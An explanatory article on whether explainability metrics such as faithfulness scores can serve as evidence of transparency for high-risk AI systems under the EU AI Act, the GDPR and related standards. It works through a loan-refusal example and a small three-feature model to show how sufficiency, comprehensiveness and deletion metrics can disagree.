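# Explainability metrics as evidence of transparency for high-risk AI systems

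## What is an explainability score, and what could it be evidence of?

An explainability metric is a rule for assigning a number, called a score, to some property of an explanation of an AI system's output. The property might be how closely the explanation matches what the model does, how little it changes when the input changes slightly, or how many factors it mentions. Researchers use these scores to compare explanation methods. Companies that sell AI systems can also use them, because European law requires systems in sensitive fields to be transparent, and a company can show a score to a customer or an authority.

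*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a 32-year-old who applies for a bank loan, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. The bank's model turns her down. Suppose a tool attached to the model lists the main reasons, with the low balance at the top, and the company behind the model reports a faithfulness score of 0.9 out of 1 for the tool. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a given input. The applicant wants to know what she can do about the refusal, the loan officer wants to know whether to trust the model in her case, and an authority may want to know whether the system is transparent enough for the law. It is not obvious how much any of them can learn from the score.

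### Providers, deployers and affected persons

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for permitted AI systems to those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, or because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates (Annex I). Günther and colleagues note that the rules will apply to the listed uses from December 2027 and to the regulated products from August 2028.

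Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, so two programs in the same bank can be classified differently. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives as a high-risk example a system that rates a person's creditworthiness from payment behaviour and income to support a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage. Software that only values the collateral for a loan is not high-risk, and neither is software that sorts customers for marketing, as long as the sorting plays no part in the credit assessment. The Act also exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Credit scoring is profiling, so the exemption is unlikely to help lenders.

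The Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. In the loan case, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both. Other parties can also be involved. For example, a credit agency may use a system to compute scores and pass them on to others, who then decide about loans, housing or telephone contracts. The European Commission counts such a system as high-risk, although the business that refuses the applicant may never have used it.

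The applicant is the affected person. She did not choose the system, has no access to it, and learns about it only from the people who used it on her.

These parties need different things from an explanation. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) contrast a developer with a loan applicant in TS 6254, their technical specification on explainability. The developer, who can change the model, benefits most from an account of its inner workings. An explanation for the applicant is more useful if it sticks to what she understands and controls, since she can change only her own circumstances. ISO/IEC accept that such an explanation can put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is a problem for anyone who relies on faithfulness scores, because the explanation that suits the applicant best may score lower than one she cannot use.

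### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models need no separate explanation. A scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments already shows how it produces a result. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote that the best explanation of a simple model "is the model itself". ISO/IEC calls this intrinsic interpretability. Access to a model's structure does not guarantee it, since a structure with millions of parameters may make no sense to anyone who inspects it. A simple form does not guarantee it either. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, pointed out that no user can grasp even a linear model, which just adds up weighted inputs, when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute significantly to the result.

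For a model that nobody can read, such as a deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the provider can supply a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. The explanation is simpler than the model and can misdescribe it. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. Faithfulness metrics are meant to measure the gap between the explanation and the model. If people can read the model directly, there is no such gap to measure.

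Feature attribution, a widespread form of post-hoc explanation, gives each input feature, such as income or age, a number for its contribution to one output. Ribeiro and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts flu. The patient's sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu. The numbers describe only how the model uses the symptoms, not whether it uses them well.

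LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, computes attributions from many altered copies of an input (a text with some of its words deleted, for instance). It runs the model on every copy and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original and limiting the number of features. The small model's weights are the explanation, and they apply only to inputs close to the original. In one demonstration, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on texts outside its training data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, and the accuracy figure had not revealed this.

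SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, starts with a reference output, usually the model's average prediction, and divides the difference between that and the actual output among the features. Since the effect of one feature can depend on which others the model already has, SHAP averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could enter. The result is the Shapley value from game theory. Exact computation is hard, so software usually approximates it. The values are easy to misread. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor with a 43-year-old patient, for whom a heart disease model gives age a SHAP value of −0.22. For a 53-year-old in the same data, the SHAP value for age is zero. The doctor can't conclude from this that the model would give the first patient a higher risk in ten years, because a change in age can also alter the shares of all the other features.

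A counterfactual explanation presents a nearby input for which the model would have decided differently. In Günther and colleagues' example, the bank suggests a balance of $14,000 to the applicant with $4,000 in her account. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted explanations to help such a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and argued that none of these aims requires the bank to reveal the internal logic of its model. One refusal usually has many counterfactuals, and the nearest is not always the most useful, since it may involve something the person cannot change.

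### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

ISO/IEC define explainability as the property of an AI system that lets "a given human audience" comprehend "the reasons for the system's behaviour", so a system can be explainable to its engineers but not to loan applicants. ISO/IEC also distinguish a rationale, on which the system actually based its decision, from a justification, which would be sufficient for the decision whether or not it played any part. For example, heavy debts might justify refusing a loan even if the model did not use debt in its decision. An explanation in ISO/IEC's sense can express either, but only a claim about what the model based its decision on can be faithful or unfaithful to the model.

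A system is transparent to a given person when the information they need to interpret its output and use it properly is available to them. Much of that information is not about individual decisions. ISO/IEC mention performance, limitations, design choices and data sources. A bank may know a model's error rates and weaknesses in detail even though nobody can explain why it refused a particular applicant. Another system may produce neat reasons for every refusal while its provider does not disclose which groups it works badly for.

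Interpretability has the least settled meaning of the three terms. Some people use it for what ISO/IEC call explainability, and ISO/IEC decline to separate the two. The term is most useful when it refers to models that people can read directly.

Sources differ on how explainability relates to transparency. ISO/IEC complain of "terminological inconsistency" in the field and leave transparency out of their own concept of explainability. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) also separates the two, treating transparency as documentation and disclosure over a system's life and explainability as a set of methods for making a model's behaviour understandable. But *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats explainability as one part of transparency, along with tracing data and processes and telling users that they are dealing with AI. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025)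 also counts interpretability and explainability as components of transparency, and notes that people often use those two words interchangeably.

If explainability is part of transparency by definition, a good explainability score already looks like partial proof of transparency. But under ISO/IEC's usage, someone still has to argue that the two are connected, which seems safer.

### From a score to a legal duty

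To get from the provider's 0.9 to the claim that the loan system is transparent enough for the law, one has to accept four things:

1. The score measures a property of the explanation, in this case its faithfulness.
2. That property shows something about the model.
3. The explanation helps the person who receives it.
4. This help is what a legal duty calls for.

Each of them can fail while the others hold.

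Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, sort the properties of explanations into three groups: faithfulness, robustness (small changes to the input leave the explanation much the same) and complexity (which includes how many features the explanation involves). They judged that these properties lack general metrics that work for every explanation method, so they used their own ratings from 1 to 5. Many faithfulness metrics "remove" a feature and measure how the output changes. But an account balance can't just be deleted from a loan application, so the evaluator has to replace it with another value, such as zero or the average balance, and that choice can change the score of the same explanation. The 0.9 may also be an average over thousands of applicants, so the explanation of this applicant's refusal could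 still be poor.

Suppose the measurement is sound and the counterfactual explanation is correct that the model would have approved her with $14,000 in her account. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reaches that amount, but the explanation was for a 32-year-old. Günther and colleagues point out that with a complex model, the approval may disappear as she ages, or even if she saves more than the bank suggested. She can't tell from the explanation whether the bank's model behaves this way, because it is a true statement about a single point and she is treating it as a description of the whole model.

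An explanation that describes the model well may also fail to help anyone. The applicant may not understand it, or it may focus on her age, which she cannot change. A loan officer may trust the model more without noticing more of its mistakes. People may also be pleased with an explanation that is false. An applicant who is told that her balance was too low has a clear plan, even if the model refused her for another reason. Researchers can find out whether an explanation improves how people do a task only by studying them as they do it.

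An explanation that helps someone may still not meet a legal duty, because a duty specifies who must tell whom about what. Reasons that help a loan officer may not meet the bank's duty to the applicant, and explaining individual refusals does not replace information about the system's limits. Sovrano and colleagues describe a "transparency gap" between explanation methods and the law. Technical work tends to treat an explanation as an account of an algorithm, while in law, explanations are meant to support accountability, human control and people's rights. Their scheme rates explanation methods against individual articles of the AI Act, but they warn that such a rating does not prove compliance.

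## What do law and standards require a high-risk system to explain?

Four provisions of the EU AI Act deal with explanation in some form. Three bind the provider, which has to document the system for the authorities (Article 11), give the deployer instructions for using it (Article 13) and design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14). The fourth requires the deployer to explain certain decisions to the people they affect (Article 86). The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, adds a duty for decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. None of these provisions specifies an explanation method, a metric for explanations or a minimum score.

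| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | Technical documentation, including the system's logic and the metrics the provider used |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A sufficiently transparent system, with instructions for use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | The people who oversee the system | A design that lets them interpret, question and override outputs |
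| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the data processing | The person whose data it is | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |

In the loan example, the AI Act requires the bank, not the company that built the model, to give the applicant an explanation, but the bank may know little about the model. A faithfulness score that the company gives the bank could be relevant to several of these duties, and each would require a different argument.

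### When the duties begin

Articles 11, 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I products, according to *Article 13*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the text. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", replaced the original Annex III date of 2 August 2026 less than a week before that date. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists the trouble with technical standards as one cause of the delay.

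A system that is on the market before the requirements start to apply to it has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using a scoring model from 2026 for years without receiving the instructions that Article 13 requires. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems are not modified.

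Fewer of the AI Act's requirements may apply to some regulated products. According to Orrick, the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where less of the Act applies. The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements where a sector's rules already contain equivalent ones.

### Documentation for the authorities

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that carry out independent conformity assessments for some systems. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, what the system is designed to optimise, and how much the different parameters matter. It must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs.

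An explainability score fits most easily under Annex IV. The annex requires the provider to report the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with other relevant requirements in the same part of the Act, which includes Articles 13 and 14. If a provider relies on a faithfulness metric to show that its system is transparent, the metric belongs in this documentation, along with dated and signed test reports. But Annex IV does not require the provider to have such a metric.

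In the Act, "robustness" refers to how well the system copes with errors, faults and unexpected conditions. The robustness of an explanation is a different property, so a good score for it would not show that the system is robust in the legal sense.

Deployers do not receive all of the technical documentation. Schnurr (2025) points out in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* that their instructions are partly a selection from it. He thinks a selection can be easier to understand and can protect trade secrets, and he also cites Luca Nannini's 2024 study of the Act's right to an explanation on the tension between transparency and secrecy. The selection must still be detailed enough to inform the deployer. An authority might therefore see how the provider computed a faithfulness score, while the bank sees only the score.

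### Instructions for the deployer

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The article does not specify how much transparency is sufficient, but its type and degree should allow providers and deployers to meet their other obligations under the Act. For a bank deploying such a system, these include following the instructions, monitoring the system and putting competent people in charge of oversight. The test is therefore whether the transparency enables the bank to do these things in practice.

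The provider must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and that deployers can understand. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which includes the changes made by the Omnibus, lists what the instructions must contain. These entries concern the interpretation of outputs:

- Article 13(3)(b)(iv) covers, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output".
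- Article 13(3)(b)(vii) covers, again "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- Article 13(3)(d) covers the human oversight measures, including any technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

If the loan system comes with a tool that computes SHAP values, the provider has to describe the tool under point (iv). If it has no such tool, the words "where applicable" suggest that the provider may have nothing to describe. Point (vii) is broader. A provider could partly meet it by stating what a credit score of 620 means and how often borrowers with that score fail to repay. That would help the loan officer interpret the score, but it would not tell her why this applicant received it.

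Article 13 mentions metrics only for accuracy. The instructions must state the level of accuracy the deployer can expect and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 has no equivalent requirement for the quality of explanations. A provider may still include its explainability score of 0.9, but the general requirements for the instructions then apply to that score too. The score is hardly complete or comprehensible if the bank can't find out what the metric compared, or which value it substituted for the account balance.

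### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who work with it can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This is the closest the Act comes to naming explanation methods, and it mentions them only as an example.

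The article also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An explanation tool may help overseers interpret the output but also worsen this bias. Schnurr cites research in which people adapted their decisions to the explanations they saw, even in later cases. People were also more likely to follow an explanation if it confirmed what they already believed. A loan officer who sees plausible but wrong explanations could become more confident and less accurate.

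Faithfulness scores can't show whether a system meets Article 14, because they compare an explanation with the model without involving a loan officer. They still have some value, since an officer who gets false explanations is unlikely to interpret the model's outputs correctly. Article 26 also requires deployers, in this case the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that gave a good explanation tool to an officer who isn't allowed to overrule the model would not satisfy the Act.

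### The affected person's right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only one of the four provisions that gives the applicant a right to an explanation. She can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the bank based its decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

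The right has several exclusions:

- It covers only Annex III systems, so a patient cannot invoke it because a doctor used a medical device that is high-risk under Annex I.
- It does not cover the Annex III systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water and electricity.
- EU law, or national law that complies with it, can make further exceptions.
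- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere.

How much the bank has to tell her is open to dispute. Schnurr reads Article 86 as a right to learn what role the system played in the procedure, not as a right to an explanation of its output. On that reading, the bank might only have to say that the model rated her below its threshold and that an employee confirmed the refusal. But the article also refers to the main elements of the decision. If the employee simply followed the model, it is hard to see what those elements could be other than the factors that drove the model's output. Under a recital to the Act, the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a bare statement about a threshold would be a poor basis. It therefore seems better to read Article 86 as including a right to an explanation of the output, at least for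 decisions that rested mainly on the model.

The bank owes the explanation, but the software company has the knowledge of the model needed to give it. Unless the bank can examine the model itself, it can pass on only what the company's instructions and tools provide. The bank's ability to meet its duty can therefore depend on the quality of the company's explanation tool, even though Article 86 does not bind the company.

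It is also unclear when the right starts to apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, the new dates concern the obligations in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. Read literally, this means the right already applies. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, Section 1, which does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A bank could argue that the right does not cover its credit scoring before then. The argument is plausible, but relying on it carries legal risk.

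### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The GDPR has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances too weak.

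The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, and it is the clearest support in any of these legal texts for a particular form of explanation.

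A company cannot refuse to give an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

The word "actually" is the most important part of the ruling for explainability metrics, because an explanation that misstates what the model used would not meet the Court's requirement. In ISO/IEC's terms, the company must give the customer the rationale for the decision, and a justification alone is not enough. Companies therefore have a legal reason to check whether their explanations are faithful. However, the Court set no minimum degree of faithfulness, and it ruled out the most complete account of the model because people would not understand it. A company that maximised faithfulness without regard to length could produce an explanation that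 the Court would reject.

If the bank's software refuses the applicant without human involvement, she can use the GDPR, and Article 86 applies only to the extent that the GDPR does not already give her the same right. If a loan officer makes the decision with the model's help, Article 86 becomes more important. However, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court treated the calculation of a score as an automated decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on the score. An agency can therefore owe the explanation even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

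The Omnibus on AI did not change these GDPR provisions. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes it as amending the AI Act and the EU regulations on aviation safety and machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. It would reword Article 22, on automated decisions, and let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. It would not change the phrase that the Court interpreted, but the change to access requests could still matter in credit cases, where companies might argue that an applicant only wants evidence for a dispute about money.

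### Does the Act require explanation methods?

Panigutti and colleagues argued in 2023 that the AI Act does not require explainable-AI methods and relies mainly on transparency, documentation and human oversight. Schnurr takes up their argument and distinguishes understanding how a system works in general from understanding why it produced a certain output. In his view, good information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations will usually be enough for deployers to interpret its outputs. Providers would need a readable model or post-hoc explanations only if a risk cannot be dealt with in another way.

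Schnurr has practical reasons for this. Post-hoc explanations can misrepresent the model, and he believes readable models are usually less accurate, though he acknowledges that some researchers dispute this. Interpretability is hard to measure, so it is equally hard to set a threshold for how much is enough. Sometimes it may be more useful to tell the loan officer how uncertain the model is about an applicant. For the general information, Schnurr recommends model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, data, test results and weaknesses.

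Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, and a less demanding reading of Article 13 would suit them as providers. CERRE states that the members are not responsible for the paper's contents, and readers can judge the argument against the text of the Act.

Article 13 requires clear information, and its entries about explaining and interpreting outputs apply only "where applicable". Some readers go further than this wording allows. For example, *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technical association VDE, describes Article 13 as "requiring clear explanations".

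The first weakness of this argument is that Panigutti and colleagues analysed the Commission's original 2021 draft, which contained neither a right to an explanation for affected persons nor the entry on a system's capabilities for explaining its output. Legislators added both later, so the final Act gives explanation a larger place than the draft did. The second weakness is that Schnurr himself is confident that model cards can cover accuracy, data and intended purpose, but writes that they cover information for interpreting outputs only "possibly to some degree". The loan officer can learn from a model card that the model often makes mistakes about self-employed applicants, but not whether self-employment had anything to do with the refusal she is handling.

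The Act is best read as requiring results and leaving the means to the provider. General information may be enough for deployers of some high-risk systems, but a bank that has to explain an individual refusal under Article 86 will struggle if nobody can interpret its model and it has no explanation method. If a provider uses such a method to supply the required information, that information has to be correct. This is probably the best legal argument for faithfulness metrics. Providers don't have to use one, but those that rely on post-hoc explanations need some way to show that the explanations are true.

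### South Korea's duty to explain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is more direct about the content of explanations. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loan applications. Article 34 requires operators to make and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. Article 3 adds the principle that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result.

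The Korean law thus mentions the criteria behind a result, whereas Article 86 mentions only "the main elements of the decision". But the Korean law is weaker in that the duty to explain applies only as far as is technically feasible, a limit that Article 86 does not contain. An operator with an opaque model might use this limit as an excuse. The Korean provisions do not name an explanation method or set a threshold either.

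### Harmonised standards

The EU addresses such general wording through harmonised standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission has the standard's reference published in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the standard gives a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows it can expect authorities to treat its system as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary.

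The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* restates that the presumption applies only to Articles 9 to 15, and only to the extent that a standard covers their requirements. Article 86 is outside that range, so a bank gets no presumption that its explanation to the applicant is good enough. Providers may choose not to follow a harmonised standard, but Annex IV then requires them to describe in detail how they have met the requirements.

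The standards that matter most for explanations are parts 2 (transparency) and 3 (human oversight) of the draft prEN 18229. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, listed both as under development in July 2026. It also listed a finished standard for the Act, EN 18286, but that standard covers quality management.

Part 3, on human oversight, is further along. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's public table of contents includes clauses on testing for automation bias, helping overseers interpret outputs, training material, and ways to disregard, override or reverse an output. An annex matches the standard to the Act's requirements.

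The clause on automation bias could matter more for explanation tools than any faithfulness metric. If the final standard requires a test for automation bias, providers will have to find out how people behave when they use the system, which a computation on the model alone will not show. The clause is probably short, since it starts on the same page as the clause on interpreting outputs, and that leaves little space for a detailed protocol or a pass mark. None of the headings mentions a metric for explanations.

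The first version may also be slow to improve. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed, as an exceptional and temporary measure, that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the enquiry among national members was positive. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. If part 3 takes this route, providers will at first have to work with the draft's text on automation bias, even if commenters found it too vague.

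Part 2, on transparency, would be the obvious place for rules about explanations. According to StandICT.eu's public summary, *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. DIN lists the German draft for January 2027. The listed title still refers to accuracy and robustness, although the abstract is about transparency. The VDE still called part 2 a draft in November 2026.

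Part 2 is not specific to any sector, according to its summary, so a numerical threshold for explanations is unlikely. The same number would have to suit credit scoring, hiring and medical devices. Schnurr instead recommends standards for individual risk domains, which could state where interpreting outputs is essential and which methods are suitable. A standard for loan applications might settle whether a lender needs counterfactual explanations, feature attributions or a readable model.

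### International standards

Two international documents are already available, but neither has the legal effect of a harmonised standard. ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), became a European standard, unchanged, in November 2025. It organises the information a company might disclose about an AI system into levels: the system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The system level, for example, covers intended purposes, limitations and uses the provider rules out. The taxonomy could help a provider structure its technical documentation or instructions for deployers.

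The taxonomy provides a common vocabulary for disclosure, but none of the headings in its table of contents is about explaining individual outputs. It also has no annex mapping it to the requirements of the AI Act, unlike the draft on human oversight. A provider could fill in the whole taxonomy carefully and still be unable to tell an applicant why the bank turned her down.

ISO/IEC present TS 6254, the 2025 technical specification whose definitions of explainability came up earlier, as practical guidance on explanations. It includes a non-exhaustive list of approaches that organisations can use to comply with regulation, but ISO/IEC do not promise that any of them is enough to comply with a particular law. The specification ends with an annex on concerns and limitations. In a March 2025 draft, the annex's topics included confirmation bias, over-interpretation, information overload and "excessive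 persuasion". The last of these is a reason for caution when measuring explanations by how convincing people find them.

Clause 7.4.2 of the specification covers evaluating the "explainability component", the part of a system that produces explanations. The next clause covers using explanations to evaluate the system itself. The two are easy to confuse. For example, when LIME revealed that a text classifier relied on words like "Posting", it helped to evaluate the classifier. This did not establish how faithful LIME's explanations are in general, which would fall under clause 7.4.2.

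The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft also defines two properties that an evaluation could measure. "Behavioural accuracy" is how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. It is a form of faithfulness, and a computer can calculate it given a fixed rule for turning an explanation into a predicted outcome. "Simulatability" is people's ability to take the information they receive, apply the criteria in their heads and arrive at the system's output. Measuring this ability directly requires human participants.

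## How is an explanation scored?

Most explainability scores are computed without human participants. To score faithfulness, for example, a program changes the input, runs the model again, and compares the new output with the output the explanation implies. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand on a small model.

### A loan model with three features

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no facts about an applicant: high debt (D), a missed payment (M) and a short account history (A). Each is 1 if it is true of her and 0 if not. The model computes a refusal score:

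s = 0.10 + 0.80·max(D, M) + 0.05·A

The term max(D, M) equals 1 if at least one of the two facts is true. High debt or a missed payment therefore adds 0.80, and having both adds no more than having one. An applicant for whom all three facts are true scores 0.95, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. To "remove" a feature, the evaluator sets it to a replacement value, here 0. With all three features removed, the score is 0.10.

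The formula shows that her debt or her missed payment alone was enough for the model to refuse her, and that her short history hardly mattered. Two common explanation methods describe this differently.

SHAP divides the 0.85 difference between her score and the reference score of 0.10 among the features. Debt gets 0.80 in the half of the orders where it enters before the missed payment and nothing in the other half, so its share is the average, 0.40. The missed payment also gets 0.40, and the short history gets 0.05.

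Feature ablation removes one feature at a time and records how far the score drops. Removing the debt changes nothing, because the missed payment keeps the score at 0.95, and removing only the missed payment changes nothing either. The attributions for D, M and A are therefore (0, 0, 0.05). Each number is true of the model, but the list is badly misleading as an explanation of the refusal because it assigns zero to the two main grounds and all of the attribution to the short history. Some faithfulness metrics detect this problem, while others give the ablation explanation a perfect score.

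### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations only name features, without giving them numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two metrics for such explanations. They worked with text classifiers, where the named features are words or passages. If R is the set of named features:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

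Lower sufficiency is better because it means the named features alone nearly reproduce the original score. Higher comprehensiveness is better because it means the score falls sharply without them. Either number can be negative if removing features makes the model more confident.

| Features named | Score if only these are kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score if these are removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
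|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| D and M | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| D and A | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If the lender names only one reason, sufficiency ranks debt far above the short history, while comprehensiveness ranks the short history slightly above debt. Both calculations are correct. Debt is enough to produce the refusal, but the refusal does not depend on it, because the missed payment would have led to the same result. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three metrics can conflict in this way at once. Their example is a model with four features and three explanations of one output, where sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a metric called infidelity each rank a different explanation first.

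To apply these metrics to attributions, the evaluator has to turn the numbers into a set of features, usually the k with the highest values. For k = 1, SHAP yields debt (D) or the missed payment (M), which tie, and ablation yields the short history (A). For k = 2, SHAP yields D and M, while ablation yields A and one of the other two. Both rankings in the table then reverse, with ablation scoring better on sufficiency (0 against 0.05) and SHAP scoring better on comprehensiveness (0.80 against 0.05).

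DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the passages people had marked as evidence in each dataset. They also averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. These percentages suit a long document but make little sense for a loan application with a dozen fields.

The same names can refer to different formulas. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses versions that record only whether the model's decision changes. Removing the short history lowers the refusal score to 0.90, which is still a refusal. Its comprehensiveness in this version is therefore 0, the same as for debt. Sufficiency is 1 if the named features alone preserve the decision, so higher is now better. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sufficiency measures how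 often inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. A bank that receives a "sufficiency of 0.9" without a definition can't tell whether the score is good or bad.

Even with a definition, a raw score is hard to judge without a comparison, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings of the words. On movie reviews, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random rankings. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the figures were 0.437 and 0.081. On reports of clinical trials, where the underlying model predicted poorly, LIME reached only 0.006 and random rankings −0.001. If a provider reported only the 0.187, readers couldn't tell whether random rankings would have scored nearly as well.

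### Deletion and insertion curves

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single k by removing the features one at a time, from most to least important, and recording the score at every step. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) did this with the pixels of images. The deletion metric is the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better, because a good ranking should make the score fall early. The insertion metric starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a larger area is better.

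SHAP ranks the loan applicant's features in the order D, M, A. Removing them in that order changes the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.95, 0.15 and then 0.10, which gives an area under the curve of 0.54. Ablation ranks them A, D, M, which gives scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10 and an area of 0.78. A lower area is better on the deletion metric, so the ablation explanation does score worse than SHAP's.

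However, deletion and insertion can conflict. The order D, A, M has the worst deletion area of all possible orders, 0.79, because the missed payment keeps the score high until it is removed in the last step. The same order has the best insertion area, also 0.79, compared with 0.78 for SHAP's order. Once debt is back in the application, restoring the missed payment adds nothing, so restoring the short history next raises the score sooner. Insertion therefore favours lists that rank only one of two interchangeable grounds near the top, while deletion favours lists that rank both there.

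*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a related pattern for images, in which deletion favours explanations that pick out a few regions sharply and insertion favours more diffuse ones. The paper argues for deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from a black picture far from it. The same argument applies to loans, where insertion starts from an applicant profile that may not resemble any real person.

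The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is closely related to the deletion metric. It averages how far the score has dropped at each step, so higher values are better, whereas lower values are better for deletion.

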